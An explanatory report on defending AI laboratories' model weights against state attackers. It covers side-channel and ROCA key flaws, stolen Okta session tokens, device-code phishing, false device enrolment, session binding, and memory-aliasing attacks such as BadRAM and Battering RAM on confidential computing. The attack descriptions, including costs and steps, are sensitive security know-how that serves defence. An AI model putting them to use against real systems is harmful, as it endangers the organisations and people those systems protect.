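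A copied key opens the victim's account at only one service, because each site has its own key pair. To get into another, the attacker must record more signatures. If the laboratory requires dual authorisation, the attacker has to copy keys from two people. Roche also recommends requiring a PIN or fingerprint before the device will sign, which the attacker would also have to steal.

The flaw extended beyond security keys. NinjaLab, Roche's company, lists as vulnerable every Infineon security microcontroller that uses Infineon's cryptographic library, including its TPMs, the chips that hold a laptop's machine identity. Roche observed the same leak in a recent TPM but did not go on to recover a key. GCVE's vulnerability record *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) also covers the YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module, before firmware 2.4.0. A laboratory could therefore have counted its employees'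 security keys, its laptops and the module that signs its session tokens as three independent layers when all three had the same flaw.

Yubico fixed the problem in firmware 5.7, released in May 2024, by replacing Infineon's cryptographic library with its own. Owners cannot update the firmware on an existing YubiKey, so getting the fix means buying a new key. NinjaLab still advises people to use affected keys rather than none, because phishing is far more common than physical attacks on keys. That is sound advice for most people, but a laboratory that expects a state attacker can afford to replace its affected keys.

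### Why a returned key raises no alarm

When a security key goes missing, its owner reports it and the company removes it from the account. After a EUCLEAK attack, the owner still has a working key and so has no reason to report it. The copy signs with the same private key, so the login server cannot distinguish it from the original. Copied SecurID seeds caused the same problem, but in that case the intruders had left traces in RSA's network.

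Signature counts can expose the copy. Many security keys count the signatures they make and include the count in each one, and the server can refuse any count that is not higher than the last. Suppose the real key is at 500 when the thief returns it. The thief logs in with the copy, which reports 501, and the server stores that number. When the owner next logs in, the real key also reports 501, and the server should lock the account. The thief can avoid a rejection by reporting 10,000, but the owner's next count will then be far below the stored one.

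The counter does not prevent the first fraudulent login. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a terabyte takes about 13 minutes, so a thief who logs in on a Friday evening could finish long before the owner returns on Monday. The server also has to check the counter and treat a wrong value as a sign of theft, but a technician might dismiss it as a glitch. Making the measurements also advances the counter, by 200 in Roche's experiment. The server could detect such a jump, but Roche points out that an attacker could make the measurements during real logins if a few signatures are enough or there is plenty of time.

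Regular re-enrolment limits how long a copied key stays useful. The employee registers the same device again, the device generates a new key pair, and the server deletes the old public key. If a laboratory does this every 90 days, a key copied at a random moment works for 45 days on average. Re-enrolling after an employee's trip abroad would often make a key stolen during the trip useless before the thief had finished the analysis. Re-enrolment needs almost no new hardware, but a vulnerable device can leak its new key in the same way, so the laboratory still has to retire vulnerable device models.

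### ROCA: private keys computed from public ones

Exploiting the earlier flaw in Infineon's chips required no theft. The flaw affected RSA, a method whose keys are made from two large secret prime numbers, p and q. The public key contains their product n, and anyone who can split n into p and q can compute the private key. Nobody has publicly come close to doing this for a 2048-bit key made from two random 1024-bit primes.

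Infineon's library did not choose its primes freely. It built each of them in the form

p = u·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where u and a were random but M was fixed. For a 2048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes. A number of this form is never divisible by any of those small primes, which presumably saved time on a slow chip, since most candidates for a large prime fail because of a small divisor. But M takes up about 971 of the prime's 1,024 bits and leaves only about 53 for u.

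This structure made the keys easy to recognise and possible to break. Dividing n by M always leaves the same remainder as dividing some power of 65537 by M, which is almost never true of an ordinary RSA key. A method published by the mathematician Don Coppersmith in the 1990s can recover a prime factor once about half of its bits are known. An attacker can guess a, which fixes the remainder of p, and use Coppersmith's method to find the rest. The researchers' main improvement was to replace M with a smaller number that left far fewer guesses to try but still gave the method enough information.

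Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *ROCA*, give the following worst-case costs. On average an attacker needs half as much.

| Key length | Time on one processor core | Cost of rented computing |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $40 to $80 |
| 2048 bits | About 141 years | $20,000 to $40,000 |

The work divides easily among machines, so 1,000 cores would break a 2048-bit key in at most about 51 days. Some longer keys are easier to break than shorter ones, because the library used a different M for each range of lengths.

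The faulty library had been in certified chips since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable keys in identity documents, login tokens, chips that protect a computer's start-up, and software signing. By October 2017 they had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Security keys on FIDO's U2F standard were not affected, because they use only elliptic-curve cryptography.

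Estonia had the most public difficulty. Its citizens use identity cards to sign documents and vote online, and CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reported that 760,000 cards needed an update. The authorities blocked the affected certificates on 3 November 2017 and began issuing new ones, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017), a technical blog post. Officials said they had no evidence of identity theft, but the attack needs only a public key, so it would leave no trace on the card, and a forged signature would look like a real one.

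Officials said large-scale vote fraud was inconceivable because of its cost, and the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange objected on cr.yp.to (2017). At $40,000 a key, breaking 760,000 keys would cost about $30 billion, which supports the officials. But CERT-EU reported that someone had already announced an attack more than ten times as efficient in some cases, and that special hardware could improve it further. A spy would also need far fewer keys. If a laboratory had 200 people with access to its weights, and each relied on a vulnerable 2048-bit key, computing all 200 would cost at most $8 million at the original price, which is within the budget RAND assigns to a single OC4 operation.

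Bernstein and Lange also guessed that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and exploited it quietly. They had no direct evidence, but early discovery by a state is plausible. A research paper had already shown in August 2016 that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, and anyone with a collection of public keys could have noticed the pattern.

EUCLEAK requires a separate physical operation for each device, and each operation risks discovery. If that risk is 5%, the chance of copying 20 keys unnoticed is about 36%. With ROCA, a state can collect public keys, identify the vulnerable ones in moments and spend money only on breaking the keys of people who matter to it. Each further key takes more computing time but adds almost no risk of discovery until somebody uses it. Replacing a stolen key with another generated by the same library does not help, because the new key has the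 same flaw.

Nemec and colleagues suggested that owners of affected chips switch from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography, which did protect them against ROCA. But Infineon's elliptic-curve code already contained the leak that Roche later found, so some owners exchanged one flaw for another. The switch was still a large improvement, because attackers could exploit ROCA remotely but needed the device to exploit the leak.

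### The warnings of December 2026

ROCA broke keys from one manufacturer's software, but a weakness in a signature algorithm itself could expose every manufacturer's keys at once. That is why a joint statement on 2 December 2026 from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director attracted so much attention. The agencies said that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. They added that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. In a separate release, the NSA nevertheless described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information and urged the operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography,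 which is designed to resist quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

The joint statement did not identify the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies have also not named the companies, described the attacks or said what the attacks would cost. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reported that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal", but said he could not give all the details yet.

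Some coverage linked the warning to research that Anthropic had published two days earlier. Anthropic's models had helped find a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards. Otto (2026) says in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's push followed this work, which Anthropic said was not a practical break. But a US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The official's account fits the NSA's advice better, since the agency told operators to adopt those same two standards faster.

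Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is reassuring for most companies but less so for AI laboratories, because the agencies denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread. Their statement is compatible with an attack that costs $50 million per key or works only under unusual conditions, and a state might well use such an attack against a laboratory's weights. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that the discoveries are themselves worth stealing, and AI companies have recently shown that intruders can get into their systems.

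The danger would depend on whether the algorithm is used for encryption or signatures. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so a weakness in encryption could expose weights that crossed a network years before. A recorded login is useless later because its nonce has expired, so an attacker has to be able to forge a signature at the time of the attack. A laboratory can therefore change its signature algorithms later than its encryption, provided it does so before an attacker can forge signatures, which is difficult for some hardware.

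### Roots of trust after a broken algorithm

Security keys commonly sign with ECDSA on a 256-bit curve called P-256. Intel's processors sign their attestation reports with ECDSA on the same curve, while AMD's server processors and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs use a 384-bit one. Laptop security chips offer both RSA and ECDSA. A large enough quantum computer could use a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994 to compute the private keys of all these devices from their public keys.

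If computing a private key took large resources, an attacker would have little reason to use them on one employee's key. The attacker could instead compute a chip maker's private root key from its public one and use it to certify chips that do not exist, which would pass every customer's attestation check.

Some parts of this system are easier to replace than others. Two new security keys for each of 5,000 employees, at $50 a key, would cost $500,000, and the laboratory could distribute them within months. It would also have to update its login servers and browsers. In 2023 Google and ETH Zürich published experimental security-key software that combines ECDSA with the algorithm later standardised as ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. ML-DSA's larger signatures make this combination harder to run on a tiny chip. An ECDSA signature on P-256 takes 64 bytes, while one from ML-DSA-87,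 the version that the NSA requires for national security systems, takes 4,627.

Servers are a harder problem. When a chip starts, its root of trust runs code that the maker fixed in permanent memory at the factory. This code checks the signature on the next program, typically against a public key whose fingerprint the maker has burned into one-time fuses. No software update can rewrite the code or the fingerprint. In a statement quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warned that hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime" and that neglecting this when buying equipment could mean replacing it at great cost.

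Later software can add post-quantum signatures, but it cannot fix a vulnerable signature check in a server's permanent code. Suppose that code accepts firmware signed with ECDSA, and the firmware then signs attestation reports with ML-DSA. An attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can load altered firmware before ML-DSA is used. The altered firmware may then have access to the ML-DSA key and can report whatever the attacker wants.

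The NSA asks organisations to begin by listing where they use cryptography. They also need to set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust, then reissue certificates and re-sign their firmware, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. New equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and Otto reports that a presidential order moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. These rules do not bind a private AI laboratory, but it buys from many of the same suppliers. Caliptra, an open design for roots of trust begun by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, added ML-DSA in its second version. The design helps a laboratory only once it is in the chips the laboratory runs, and an accelerator bought in 2026 and used for five years will run until 2031.

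A laboratory can depend less on the maker's root key for its older accelerators by recording each chip's public key on delivery and configuring the key-management service to refuse any chip not on the list, even one with a valid certificate. An attacker could then no longer use a forged root to invent new chips, and would have to compute the key of a particular machine that the laboratory owns. The altered-firmware attack would still be possible, so the machines also need isolation and monitoring, which the NSA recommends for any system that its owner cannot fix at once.

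## Replayed sessions and falsely enrolled devices

Spies can often get into an account without copying or computing a device's key, which would take special equipment, a lot of computing or a new mathematical discovery. A security key protects the login, but somebody has to register it to the account beforehand, and a session token keeps the user logged in afterwards. Russian intelligence has registered its own devices on other people's accounts. In 2023 an unidentified intruder stole session tokens from Okta, an American company that runs login systems for other companies, and used them to enter its customers' accounts.

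### Why a session token works for anyone

A security key defeats a fake login page because its signature covers the site's name, but it signs only once, at login. The web's basic protocol treats each request separately, so the browser has to send a session token with each one, usually as a small piece of data called a cookie. The server normally doesn't check which machine sent the token, which is called a bearer token because it works for anyone who has it.

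The browser has to read its cookies to send them, so a malicious program with the same privileges can read them too. In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, a post on Google's security blog, Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) conclude that software alone cannot reliably prevent this on any operating system. They describe a criminal market where cookies are harvested by malware such as LummaC2 and the resulting access is sold in bundles. A state could also buy this access.

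### The tokens in Okta's support files

Cookies can leak without malware on the victim's machine. Support engineers diagnosing a fault often ask the customer for a HAR file, which records what the browser sent and received. The file includes live session tokens unless someone removes the cookies first.

Okta kept such files in its customer support system. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) is the company's account of their theft, written by its chief security officer. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to files belonging to 134 customers and used tokens from them to take over sessions at five. The intruder entered through a service account, which is used by software rather than a person. The account's password had been saved in an Okta employee's personal Google profile, which the employee had signed in to on a work laptop.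 Okta thinks the intruder most likely got the password by compromising the employee's personal Google account or personal device.

One of the five customers was Cloudflare, whose staff log in with hardware keys. Those keys kept attackers out of Cloudflare when they breached Okta in 2022, but did not help in October 2023, when the intruder took a session token from a support ticket that a Cloudflare employee had created. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) reports that the stolen session had administrator privileges and that the intruder compromised two employees' Okta accounts. Cloudflare noticed the intrusion more than 24 hours before Okta's warning and contained it before the intruder could establish lasting access.

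The intruder entered Cloudflare on 18 October, a day after Okta disabled the service account, because disabling the account did not cancel the tokens already copied. Okta also had to find every stolen file and revoke the tokens inside, and its logs slowed the search. They recorded one kind of event when someone opened a file from a support case and another when someone went directly to the list of files, as the intruder did. Okta searched for the first kind and missed the downloads for 14 days, until a customer, the security company BeyondTrust, supplied a suspicious network address. A laboratory that logs reads of its weights faces the same risk if one route to the files produces a record that nobody monitors.

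Okta has not named the intruder, so the public evidence does not establish that a state stole the tokens. The evidence of state involvement is stronger for a second intrusion at Cloudflare that November. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of credentials after the Okta breach but missed one access token and three service-account credentials that staff wrongly believed were unused. An intruder used these to enter the company's internal wiki, bug database and source-code system. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, say that Cloudflare consulted colleagues in industry and government and believes a nation state was responsible, but they name no country. Their account attributes the October theft and the November intrusion to the same attacker, although stolen credentials can be sold or passed on.

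In November the intruder tried and failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta system and its customer dashboard. Prince and colleagues credit the security keys, along with firewall rules and access controls, with keeping the intruder out of other systems. But the intruder still viewed 120 source-code repositories and read bug reports about replacing secrets and bypassing login checks. They also created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the stolen one.

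Okta responded by tying administrators' sessions to a network location and requiring a new login when the network changes. This stops a thief who copies a token and uses it from an obviously different network. A state can try to disguise its location. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen Russian intelligence route its traffic through household internet connections to make it look like an ordinary user's.

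### Device-code phishing

In the Okta case, the attacker copied a token that a server had issued to someone else. An attacker can also get the server to issue them a token directly.

Some devices, such as meeting-room screens, cannot show a full login page. They display a short code instead, which the user types into the real login page on a laptop or phone. After the user logs in, the server sends the tokens to the device that requested the code. In device-code phishing, a form of relay attack, the attacker requests the code and persuades the victim to enter it. A security key gives no protection because the employee is using their own key on the genuine login page, with the correct site name and a fresh nonce. The key's signature does not cover which machine will receive the tokens.

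Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes a group that had been using device code phishing since August 2024. Its targets included governments, defence and telecommunications organisations, and technology companies on several continents. The group posed as a prominent person on WhatsApp, Signal or Microsoft Teams, built rapport with the target, and sent an online meeting invitation with the code disguised as the meeting ID. From each compromised account, it sent the same lure to the victim's colleagues and searched the victim's mail for words such as "password", "admin" and "secret".

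In February 2025 Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that Storm-2372 was aligned with Russia's interests. On 31 July 2026 it reassessed the group as a part of Midnight Blizzard that specialises in getting initial access. The NCSC and agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand consider Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, almost certainly part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. If both assessments are right, a state ran the campaign. Microsoft linked Storm-2372 to Midnight Blizzard through technical and operational overlaps that outsiders cannot fully check.

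The method has since become easier to use. A device code normally expires after 15 minutes, which limits an attacker who has to e-mail it and wait. In a post on a later campaign, Microsoft reports that attackers got around this limit by generating codes automatically. Microsoft also links large-scale abuse of the method to EvilTokens, a phishing kit that criminals can rent.

Microsoft advises organisations to block device-code logins wherever they can. A laboratory is likely to have engineers who use these logins for command-line tools on remote servers that have no browser, and they will need another way to log in before the laboratory can block them.

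The day after publishing its warning, Microsoft added that Storm-2372 had begun using phished tokens to register its own device with the victim's organisation. The group could then use that device's identity to obtain further tokens and collect e-mail.

### Enrolling a false device

At enrolment, when a server first records a user's device, it has no key on file to check against and must rely on other evidence, such as a password, an e-mailed link or an existing session. An attacker who can supply that evidence can enrol a security key bought in a shop, without forging a device. The key's certificate will correctly identify its manufacturer, but it contains no information about who is holding the key.

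Enrolling an attacker's device is easier on an unused account, because nobody is there to notice an unexpected alert. *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access* (2022), a joint warning from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, describes a case at a non-governmental organisation that began as early as May 2021. The organisation used Duo, a product that asks for confirmation from a second device at login. Duo had removed one account's device after a long period of inactivity, but the organisation had not disabled the account. The intruders guessed the account's simple password, and Duo's default settings then let them enrol a new device.

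From that one account, the intruders exploited a flaw in Windows to become administrators, then cut the connection between the organisation's login system and Duo's server. Duo's Windows software was set by default to "fail open", so it let users in without the second check if it could not reach the server. This in effect switched off the check for every active account in the Windows domain, though the intruders still needed each account's password. The setting exists so that a network fault does not lock out a whole company, but a laboratory should prefer a lockout for systems that hold weights.

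The 2022 warning attributes the intrusion to Russian state-sponsored actors without naming an agency. NCSC's *SVR cyber actors adapt tactics for initial cloud access* (2024), endorsed by agencies in the other four countries, reports that operators from a specific agency, the SVR, targeted accounts left behind by former employees and registered their own devices after getting into victims' cloud systems. In some cases they sent a user repeated login prompts until the user accepted one. After one incident in which every user had to reset their password, the operators regained access by logging in to inactive accounts and following the reset instructions.

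The advisory lists dormant accounts and device registration as separate techniques, but APT29 has combined them. *Microsoft Cloud Services Are Vulnerable To Nefarious Cozy Bear MFA Hacking Campaign* (Wasson) describes a case, found by the security company Mandiant, in which the group guessed the password of a never-used account. The account had no second device, so the group enrolled one and connected to the organisation's private network. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, also records the group enrolling a device on a dormant account.

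None of these accounts says that the intruders enrolled a hardware security key, but a login server that lets an intruder register a phone may well let them register a key too. The intruder's later logins would then pass every cryptographic check.

The NCSC knows of instances in which stricter rules on which devices could enrol kept SVR operators out. It recommends enrolling devices automatically before employees receive them, or else requiring a login method that resists phishing. A laboratory could apply the same idea to security keys by recording each one on delivery and refusing any other, much as it might list its own accelerators.

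### Lost keys and fallback logins

A small team can enrol its keys in one afternoon with everyone in the room, but a large laboratory has to keep enrolling new devices. If 1,000 people join in a year, 250 lose a key and 1,500 receive a replacement laptop, staff must approve at least 11 new devices on an average working day. Most requests will be genuine and many will be urgent, which helps an impostor who rings the helpdesk claiming to have left a key on a train.

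Google Cloud advises helpdesks to confirm who is asking before they enrol a device or change how someone logs in, for example by checking an identity document in person or on camera. It also suggests challenge questions, but a state may already have the answers. Video calls are weaker evidence than they used to be because AI can imitate faces and voices so well. A laboratory can insist on a visit in person for the relatively few people who can reach the weights. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* reports that the intruder also downloaded a list of customers' names and e-mail addresses, which an impostor might use to prepare a call to a helpdesk.

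Issuing two keys to each employee removes much of the need for the helpdesk to judge callers' stories, because someone who loses one key can use the other to authorise its replacement. The server should require a fresh touch of the remaining key before it adds a new device. If a session token is enough, someone who steals a token with a few hours left can use it to enrol a device that works until somebody removes it.

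Fallback methods are harder to give up. An account that accepts either a security key or a code sent by text message is only as secure as the text message, because the attacker can choose which to use. An employee who has lost every key would have to start enrolment over under RAND's ban on key recovery at SL5.

Software logs in through service accounts, so no person is there to touch a security key. The NCSC notes that these accounts are hard to protect with a second login step and often have high privileges. Attackers used stolen service-account credentials to get into both Okta's support system and Cloudflare's internal tools. In an AI laboratory, the software that starts training runs and loads models onto servers needs service accounts, some of which must be able to read weights. Machine identities and attestation can protect these accounts better than passwords can. The NCSC also suggests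 creating decoy service accounts that no real software uses, so that any login to one is a strong sign of an intruder.

### Binding a session to its device

Most of the stolen tokens in these cases worked because the server did not check which machine presented them. Servers can prevent this by binding each session to a key inside the user's device. The main method for web browsers is Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), which Google developed with input from Microsoft and is standardising through the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

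After a normal login, the browser has the laptop's security chip create a new key pair and sends the public key to the server. The server issues a cookie that expires quickly, after ten minutes in the example in W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials explainer*. When it expires, the browser renews it without any action by the employee. The browser holds back its next request until the chip has signed a fresh challenge from the server and the server has issued another short-lived cookie.

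The chip signs only at each renewal, not at each request, because signing is slow. In Google's tests on Windows laptops, the median signature took 200 milliseconds, and one in 20 took 600 milliseconds or longer. A page that needed 100 requests would take 20 seconds to load if the chip signed them one after another. Signing only at renewals means that a thief can use a copied cookie until the next one. If a ten-minute cookie is stolen at a random moment, the thief has five minutes on average, compared with 15 days for a 30-day cookie. But ten minutes is long enough to copy most of a terabyte over a fast connection. A server that releases weights handles far fewer requests than a website, so it can require a new signature for each one.

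Binding tokens to devices would have made most of the tokens in Okta's support files useless, since an intruder reading a file days later would have found only expired cookies. It would not have stopped Storm-2372, because in device-code phishing the server issues the tokens directly to the attacker's machine, so there is no legitimate device to bind them to. Once the group had registered its own device, it could have answered later challenges with that device's key.

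Deployment moved quickly in 2026, mostly at Google. On 28 May, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced that the protection was on by default in Chrome on Windows for both business and personal Google accounts. Administrators cannot turn it off. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* found a gradual release on Macs beginning with Chrome 147, though his own Mac was in a test group for which Google had disabled the protection. Microsoft's trial in its Edge browser ended in October 2025. As of February 2026, Chromium's *Intent to Ship* (2026) listed no position from the makers of Firefox or Safari.

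Every other website has to add the feature to its own servers. Okta took part in the trials, and Helme's company, Report URI, had extended it to 10% of its users. Google says it has seen a significant fall in session theft where the protection is active, but its announcement gives no figures.

A session can also be unprotected without anyone noticing. If a laptop has no suitable chip, or the browser doesn't support DBSC, the site normally uses an ordinary cookie instead. This is convenient for the public, but an organisation can switch on DBSC and still have many unbound sessions. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. A laboratory can have its most sensitive systems refuse unbound sessions, but this locks out an employee whose chip fails.

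Single sign-on leaves another gap. Employees typically log in once with a provider such as Okta, which then confirms their identity to dozens of applications, each with its own session. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), explains that malware with brief access to a laptop could use the existing login to start a session at another application and bind it to a key the malware had created, which the attacker could then take off the laptop. The draft's solution is to have every application use the key from the original login. In April 2026, Ackerman and colleagues still listed this fix among future improvements.

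### Malicious code on the genuine device

Even a perfectly bound session does not protect against malicious code on the laptop it is bound to. The code cannot copy the key out of the chip, but on most systems it can use the chip to sign, just as the browser does. W3C states that DBSC does not prevent this. If the malware is already on the laptop when the employee logs in, it can also bind the session to a key or chip that the attacker controls, so the attacker can continue using the session after the laptop has been cleaned. W3C's planned extension for companies would prevent this second attack by tying each session key to a device key created earlier, when the laptop was presumably clean.

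Forcing an attacker to work through the employee's laptop is still useful. Google's engineers expect malware to be easier to detect there, and the attacker loses access when the laptop is switched off. A terabyte passing through a researcher's laptop should also be conspicuous. However, if the researcher can start jobs in the data centre, the malware can submit one that copies the weights somewhere less well guarded without passing them through the laptop.

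Requiring employees to touch a security key for each job gives limited protection. The touch shows that a person was present, but most security keys have no screen, so the employee cannot see which request the key is approving. Malware on the employee's computer could display a routine fine-tuning job and submit a different one. A laboratory can counter this by having a second person read and approve the request on a separate machine, which the attacker would also have to compromise.

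## Replayed memory: BadRAM and Battering RAM

Once two people have approved a job, it often runs on another company's server, because frontier developers rent much of their computing power. Even in their own buildings, developers need technicians who handle the machines but have no reason to read the weights. On an ordinary rented server, a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware into virtual machines for different customers and can read or change everything in their memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that cloud companies' usual safeguards, such as background checks and access audits, do not remove this access.

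Confidential computing means running code in trusted execution environments, which encrypt their memory so that even the hypervisor cannot read it. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth among the most important ways to improve AI security. Since 2024, however, academic researchers have repeatedly defeated the server versions of this protection with parts costing between $10 and $159. Their devices made the processor accept old or misplaced memory contents as current, without breaking the encryption.

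### How a server encrypts its memory

A processor holds only a little data on its chip and sends the rest over exposed wiring to memory modules, which are circuit boards that plug into the mainboard. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX and SGX encrypt each block of data as it leaves the processor and decrypt it when it returns. SEV-SNP and TDX protect whole virtual machines, while SGX protects only part of a program, called an enclave. In AMD's design, a small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine, and the hypervisor never sees the key.

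Encryption alone would not stop a hostile hypervisor from overwriting encrypted data or moving it around. AMD's processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and check it before allowing an access. This check stops software from putting old data back. But it works by address, so it fails if two addresses lead to the same memory cell. It also has no effect on a device attached to the wiring outside the processor.

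### Why old data still decrypts

The ciphertext c that a server stores depends on three things: the key k, the address a and the data x.

c = E(k, a, x)

Because the address is part of the calculation, the same data looks different in different places. Nothing in the calculation changes with time, however.

Suppose address 5000 records whether a certain user may read the weights. On Monday it holds "yes", which the processor encrypts as A7. On Tuesday an administrator changes it to "no", which the processor encrypts as 3C. On Wednesday an attacker who saved A7 and can write to the memory chip puts it back, and the processor decrypts it as "yes". The attacker never learns the key, so they can restore an old value but cannot forge an arbitrary one. The encryption also depends on the address, so A7 would decrypt to noise at address 6000.

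An authentication tag, a short code computed from the ciphertext with a secret key, does not solve this, because the attacker can save the old tag and restore it along with the old data. The processor also needs a record of each block's latest version number. At eight bytes per 64-byte block, the version numbers for a terabyte of memory would take up 125 gigabytes, far more than fits on the processor. They have to go into the same untrusted memory, where an attacker could roll them back too.

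Intel's original SGX, now called classic SGX, solved this with a tree of version numbers. Each group of version numbers had a further number above it, each group of those had another, and the processor kept only the top of the tree on its chip. Rolling back any block would have produced a mismatch somewhere on the way up. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why the company gave up the tree for large servers. Each extra level multiplies the memory the tree can protect by eight, so going from 128 megabytes to a terabyte would take five more levels. The processor may have to fetch numbers from several levels to check one block, which slows programs down, and the tree takes up memory that customers could otherwise use.

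Intel's server version, scalable SGX, dropped the tree. According to the paper's comparison of the two designs, the new one lacks integrity and replay protection against hardware attacks. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV use the same encryption mode as the newer SGX, and this mode has no built-in defence against replay, according to *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024). Intel had accepted a known weakness in exchange for speed and capacity. It also saw that software could exploit the weakness if two addresses led to the same memory cell, so it added checks for such duplicates, called aliases.

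### BadRAM: a module that misreports its size

Every memory module has a small configuration chip that reports the module's size when the server starts. Researchers from KU Leuven and the universities of Lübeck and Birmingham found that they could rewrite this chip, and published the result as BadRAM in December 2024.

If a 16 GB memory module reports a capacity of 32 GB, the server uses addresses that don't exist on the module. The module ignores the extra address bit, so addresses a and a + 16 GB reach the same cell. AMD's ownership table protects a, but the hypervisor can use a + 16 GB to save the cell's encrypted contents and write them back later.

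The data vulnerable to replay included the fingerprint of a virtual machine's code, which a remote customer relies on in attestation. AMD's security processor stores this fingerprint in an encrypted page in ordinary memory. An attacker who can replace that page's contents can give a backdoored virtual machine the fingerprint of a clean one. Tom's Hardware's *BadRAM attack breaches AMD secure VMs* reports that the researchers could fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into any virtual machine protected by SEV.

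The equipment, a small hobbyist computer, a memory socket and a 9-volt battery, cost about $10. An attacker needed to handle a module only once, so a technician could do it in the data centre or a supplier could do it before delivery. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists two routes that need no physical access: administrator-level control of a server whose modules leave the configuration chip unlocked, and control over the server's start-up firmware updates.

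AMD confirmed that the flaw affected its third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors and rated its severity as medium. The researchers told AMD about it on 26 February 2024, according to Claburn, and AMD published its fix on 10 December. New firmware checks for aliases each time the server starts, and the attestation report records whether the check passed, so a key-management service can refuse a server that has not passed it. AMD also advises buying memory modules that lock their configuration chips.

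Intel's scalable SGX and TDX already checked for aliases and were not affected. Classic SGX was partly vulnerable, but its encryption includes integrity and freshness protection, and *Rogue Memory*, the researchers' account, concludes that this combination removes almost all of the risk.

### Battering RAM: a board that passes the start-up check

A start-up check does not help if the aliases appear afterwards. In 2025, researchers from KU Leuven and Birmingham demonstrated this with Battering RAM, an attack that uses a small interposer they built for less than €50. While the server starts, the board passes every signal between the processor and the memory through unchanged, so the check detects nothing. When the attacker flips a switch, the board redirects chosen addresses. The Hacker News (2025) reported that this let the researchers corrupt or replay encrypted memory on both SGX and SEV-SNP.

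The attack was worse for Intel's processors because SGX encrypts all enclaves on a machine with the same key. An attacker can save a victim's encrypted data, wait until the same address belongs to their own enclave, and put the data back, and the processor will decrypt it. Intel acknowledged that the board let the researchers read and write anything in SGX-protected memory, and that such attacks can reach the keys a processor uses to sign its attestation reports. On AMD's processors, each virtual machine has its own key, so the same trick would produce noise, but an attacker can still replay old data to the virtual machine it came from.

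Battering RAM needs more access than BadRAM. Someone has to open the server and fit the board, or fit it during shipping. The attacker also has to control the server's software. The attack worked only on DDR4, the older of the two memory types in current servers. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) describes Battering RAM as specific to platforms with third-generation Xeon processors.

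Neither company offered a repair for the affected machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) states that no mitigation will follow because the attack falls outside the published threat model for SEV-SNP. Four weeks later AMD gave the same answer about attacks on the newer DDR5 memory. Intel declined to register Battering RAM as a vulnerability. It did point customers to an optional "cryptographic integrity" mode that adds protection against aliases on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

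### DDRop and the software-only attacks of 2026

DDR5 sends commands in a different format, which makes it impractical to redirect addresses with a cheap board, so for a year after Battering RAM, moving to DDR5 looked like a partial solution. WireTap and TEE.fail, two other 2025 attacks, read encrypted traffic but did not alter it. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a board that alters what DDR5 memory holds.

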